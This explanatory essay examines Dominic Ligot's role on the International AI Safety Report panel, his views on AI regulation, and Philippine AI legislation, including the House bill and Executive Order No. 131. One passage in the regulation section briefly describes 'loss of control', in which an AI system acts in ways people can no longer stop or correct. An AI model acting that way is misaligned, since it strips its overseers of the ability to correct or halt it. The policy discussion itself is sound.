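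Others feared they were learning to use the tools that would replace them. Outsourcing, marketing and content creation faced immediate pressure, while regulated professions were safer for the time being. Some companies had responded by hiring fewer juniors or switching to contractors, and others had redesigned jobs around the new tools. Norhashim and Chen give no employment figures, so their report can't show whether outsourcing has lost jobs overall, and an industry can keep growing even if it hires fewer beginners.

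Their evidence suggests that Ligot overstates how much the outcome depends on the worker. Two call-centre agents may learn the same tools equally well, but only one may keep her job, because her employer redesigned it and the other's didn't. The industry they work in also matters, and few people can change industries quickly.

The loss of junior posts is a particular problem for the kind of teaching Ligot has promoted. Someone who finishes a SPARTA pathway and wants to become an analyst will usually have to start in a junior post. If managers can get the same charts and summaries from a chatbot, they have less reason to hire that person, however skilled with AI. The participants proposed that employers create transitional jobs, such as reviewing AI output, that could grow into permanent careers.

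## The Philippine seat on the International AI Safety Report panel

In November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries represented there agreed to support an international report on frontier AI, the most advanced AI systems, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). An interim edition came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris.

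The organisers took some of their principles from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. Like the climate panel's scientists, Bengio's writers review research for governments without recommending policies.

### What a panel member does

Each of the 30 countries invited to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD.

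Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Bengio, picks the writers and decides the scope and wording. The panel meets at least twice during work on each report, and its members comment on drafts. If they can't agree, Bengio makes the final decision. A member who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

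A country with a seat on the panel has a reviewer of the report, not an author. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the second full edition that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any approach to regulation. Ligot's recommendations on regulation are therefore his own opinions, and the report doesn't back them.

This panel is separate from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, although Bengio helps lead both. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists his co-chair there as Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The UN's experts serve in a personal capacity, whereas Ligot's government had to nominate him.

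### When Ligot held the seat

Britain announced the panel on 1 February 2024. The blogger Stephen Arnold reproduced the list of members the next day, and the entry for the Philippines was only "Awaiting nomination" (*An International AI Panel*, 2024). Ligot must have joined within the next few months, because the interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists him as a member. The interim edition thanks the panel for helping to set the scope and later commenting on the full draft, though Ligot may have joined too late to discuss the scope.

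The DICT, the government's technology department, nominated Ligot, according to *Strengthening AI Governance and Ethics in the Philippines with Expert Training* (2025) by Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, then an undersecretary there. She does not explain how the department chose him.

| Date | Document | Entry for the Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | First list of members | Awaiting nomination |
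| May 2024 | Interim report | Dominic Ligot, CirroLytix |
| January 2025 | First full report | Dominic Vincent Ligot, CirroLytix |
| July 2025 | Updated list of members | Awaiting nomination |
| February 2026 | Second full report | Country named, member not named |

The January 2025 entry comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the July entry from the UK government's web page of the same name, last updated on 4 July 2025. The web page gives no reason for the vacancy, which may have been routine. The rules call for a membership review after each summit, and the Paris summit had taken place in February. Australia's seat was also vacant, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates had changed their members. The DICT also had new leaders, who may not yet have nominated anyone.

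Someone from the Philippines probably worked on the 2026 edition. According to the summary of Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website, 29 nations each nominated a representative, and the report's list of nominating countries reaches 29 only if the Philippines is included. The government may have nominated Ligot again or chosen someone else. For comparison, Australia filled its seat with Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*.

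In March 2026 the website of Ligot's own group, Data and AI Ethics PH, still listed him as the country's representative. This is weak evidence that he still held the seat, because groups often leave old biographies online and his group doesn't nominate the representative. The dated documents show him on the panel in May 2024 and January 2025, and the seat empty by July 2025.

### What the Philippines contributed

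Most panel members in January 2025 worked for governments, universities or research institutes. Only three are listed under a company: Ligot, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel. Arnold had complained that academics and political professionals dominated the original list, and that a panel wrote reports too slowly to keep up with AI. The first complaint did not apply to Ligot, who ran projects in a small business.

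Batapa-Sigue wrote that the DICT "played a key role" in the report through Ligot, which overstates the part of one reviewer among 33. She also wrote that the Philippines had concentrated on the effect of automation on jobs in developing economies, the gap in AI research between countries, and fake content. These choices make sense for a country that depends on outsourcing and whose people spend a lot of time on social media.

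The January 2025 report has sections on all three subjects, but the interim report had already covered them. Bengio's writers would very likely have covered jobs and deepfakes even if the Philippine seat had stayed empty. Ligot may have improved those sections in either edition. The lists of contributors give names and institutions but not what each member suggested, so they can't confirm her account.

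For the 2026 edition, the writers narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept sections on two of the three subjects, jobs and AI-generated content, but dropped the one on the research gap. If that gap was a Philippine priority, the second edition served the country less well than the first.

Panel members are also supposed to promote the findings at home. *AI risks include child porn, existential threats*, Icamina's article in The Philippine Star, named Ligot as a member but did not quote him. His comments appear in an article that Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2025) published on her own website that February. Her article makes an important error in crediting the report with calling for stronger governance frameworks and describing the DICT's own AI principles, called EUREKA, as closely aligned with the report's "recommendations". The report does not recommend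 specific policies, so it can't be cited as support for EUREKA, even if the principles are sensible.

### Who should make AI policy

Ligot's first comment in that article was "When crafting AI policy teams, we need to seriously consider positionality," meaning the way people's backgrounds shape their judgement. Bankers may think first of fraud, for instance, and teachers of cheating. Ligot warned that teams that ignore their own biases may write policies that reinforce existing inequalities.

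No writer or senior adviser on the 2025 International AI Safety Report listed an affiliation with a Southeast Asian institution. The region's named experts were the panel members from Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, who could comment on the text but had no final say over it. In his August 2025 column, Ligot wrote that he is often the only Filipino at international meetings and feels "that weight".

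Ligot's own business interests could also affect his views on AI regulation. Strict rules could raise CirroLytix's costs and slow its customers down, but they could also bring it work, since firms would need training in how to comply. By his own standard, a policy team should take these interests into account.

His second comment was that policymakers and scientists "do not always speak the same language". He said that policymakers reason from principles and guidelines, while scientists reason from data and experiments. For example, a legislator might start from the principle that AI must be fair, while a researcher would ask which measure of fairness to use and what the error rate is.

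The main difficulty is that the data often come too late, and a shared language would not change that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Soft and domain-specific, or hard and horizontal

In the same article, Ligot said that AI changes so fast that it needs "a soft and domain-specific approach". He contrasted this with "hard and horizontal" regulation, which applies strict rules across all industries.

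He was combining two choices. One is between soft rules, which are guidance, and hard rules, which are laws with penalties for breaking them. The other is between domain-specific regulation, which has separate rules for fields such as health or finance, and horizontal regulation, which applies the same rules to every industry. A central bank's binding rule on credit scoring would be hard and domain-specific, while a voluntary list of principles for all AI would be soft and horizontal.

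AI does change fast enough to cause trouble for lawmakers. Bengio's writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results from o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. A law that named particular tests or abilities could have gone out of date just as quickly.

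This is a good argument for soft rules, because an agency can revise guidance much faster than a legislature can amend a law. It is a weaker argument for domain-specific rules. A health regulator's detailed rules can become outdated as fast as a general law, and if every field has its own rules, many regulators have to update them separately.

The best case for horizontal rules starts with the fact that a hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same general-purpose AI model, so one flaw can cause harm in all three places. The health regulator can check how the hospital uses the model but has little power over the company that trained it. Some harms also have no obvious regulator, such as deepfakes of private people and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. The 2025 report has sections on fake content, loss of control and single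 points of failure.

*AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, an opinion piece on the Inquirer newspaper's technology site, argues against bills modelled on the EU's AI Act because few companies in the Philippines train frontier AI. The EU wrote its law for places that build frontier AI as well as use it, while in the Philippines the harm comes from use. This is a strong objection to copying rules for developers, but a horizontal law can also bind the businesses that use AI. For example, a single right to an explanation could protect patients, borrowers and job applicants.

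Ligot acknowledged the "allure" of hard, horizontal rules but did not respond to the arguments for them. He said that "the market is evenly split" between the two philosophies, without giving figures, and that the challenge was to find the right balance. In his comments on the report, he discussed how to make policy but took no position on loss of control or biological attacks. Domain-specific regulation handles these risks least well, so his approach needs to address them.

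Some of his other proposals go beyond voluntary or industry-specific rules. The code of conduct he wanted in 2018 would have covered everyone who works with data, in any industry. In 2025 he compared AI safeguards to fire exits, which are compulsory in most public buildings. A theatre needs more exits than a corner shop, but the owner of either can't decide to have none. If the comparison holds, it supports a general law with stricter duties where the danger is greater.

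Ligot has been more direct about the danger of too much regulation. Asked in August 2025 what kept him up at night, he named the misuse of AI and "government overregulating AI" until it kills innovation. Ivan John Uy, who headed the DICT when it nominated Ligot, had given a similar warning that January, according to *DICT chief* (2025), an Inquirer report. Batapa-Sigue later recalled that the department also planned to test domain-specific guidelines with selected agencies by the end of 2025. Ligot's views were close to those of the officials who chose him. He may have influenced them, or they may have picked him because they already agreed.

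### The House bill

Philippine lawmakers have since moved towards a general law. Members of the current Congress have filed at least 50 AI bills and resolutions, according to *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* on the Inquirer's technology site. The Manila Times (2026) reported in July that Javier Miguel Benitez had combined 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech into one proposal in the House of Representatives. The proposal would create a Philippine AI Commission under the DICT and give AI users a bill of rights. "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk," Benitez told a business audience.

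Florano, Marfil and colleagues, in *Shaping the Blueprint*, a policy brief from the University of the Philippines, describe how a draft of the bill would work. It sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- **Prohibited** systems are illegal.
- **High-risk** systems need full registration and an assessment that they meet the rules.
- **Limited-risk** systems need only a light notification.
- **Minimal-risk** systems are exempt from registration.

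Fines range from 100,000 to 10 million pesos, and prison terms range from six months to twelve years. A company that can document that it followed recognised standards gets some protection.

The draft would impose binding rules across industries, but it includes some of what Ligot wants. The commission would have to consult industry-specific regulators when writing the detailed rules. The draft also presumes that AI is high-risk in certain fields, including health care, education, employment and finance, so the strictest duties would depend partly on the field. The commission could update its rules without waiting for Congress, which partly addresses his concern about speed. It could not use its powers until it met set standards of readiness, according to The Manila Times. The prison terms differ most from his position.

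Florano and colleagues wrote their brief after a forum on the bill in May 2026. Of the 49 people who answered a poll question there, 40 preferred a framework law to a sectoral one. A framework law sets general principles and leaves the details to agencies, so preferring one doesn't mean wanting identical rules in every industry. People who attend a forum on an AI bill also aren't typical of the public, or even of businesses.

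Three of the forum's speakers came from CirroLytix: Claire Tayco, Carl Javier and Ivan Pulanco. The brief does not name Ligot. It reports poll results instead of what each speaker argued, and it does not trace any part of the bill to the company. CirroLytix took part in the debate, but there is no evidence that it or Ligot changed the bill's text.

### Executive Order No. 131

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order No. 131 on 12 November 2026, before Congress had passed a general AI law. The order adopts a national framework for AI governance and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The framework covers ethics, standards, resources and a "risk-based policy toolkit".

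The order is closer to Ligot's position than the House bill is. It is horizontal, since it sets one direction for the whole government, but it mainly coordinates agencies. It can't create new crimes or prison terms, which would need a law from Congress. If each agency uses the toolkit to write guidance for its own field, the result could closely resemble the soft, domain-specific approach he described in 2025. He made those comments before both the order and Benitez's combined bill, so they can't show what he thinks of either text.

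The order also makes the Executive Secretary, the president's chief aide, chair of the council and the economic planning secretary vice chair, so the DICT does not lead it. In February 2025 Batapa-Sigue had written that the DICT wanted AI governance housed within its own department. The House bill would still attach the new commission to the DICT, so if it passes, the government will have to settle how the council and the commission divide the work.

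Ligot's own Project AEDES would probably count as high-risk under the bill, whose high-risk fields include health care and disaster warning. CirroLytix would then have to register the system and have it assessed. If the assessment covered accuracy, the company would need the kind of evidence that its planned trial in Zamboanga City was supposed to provide.
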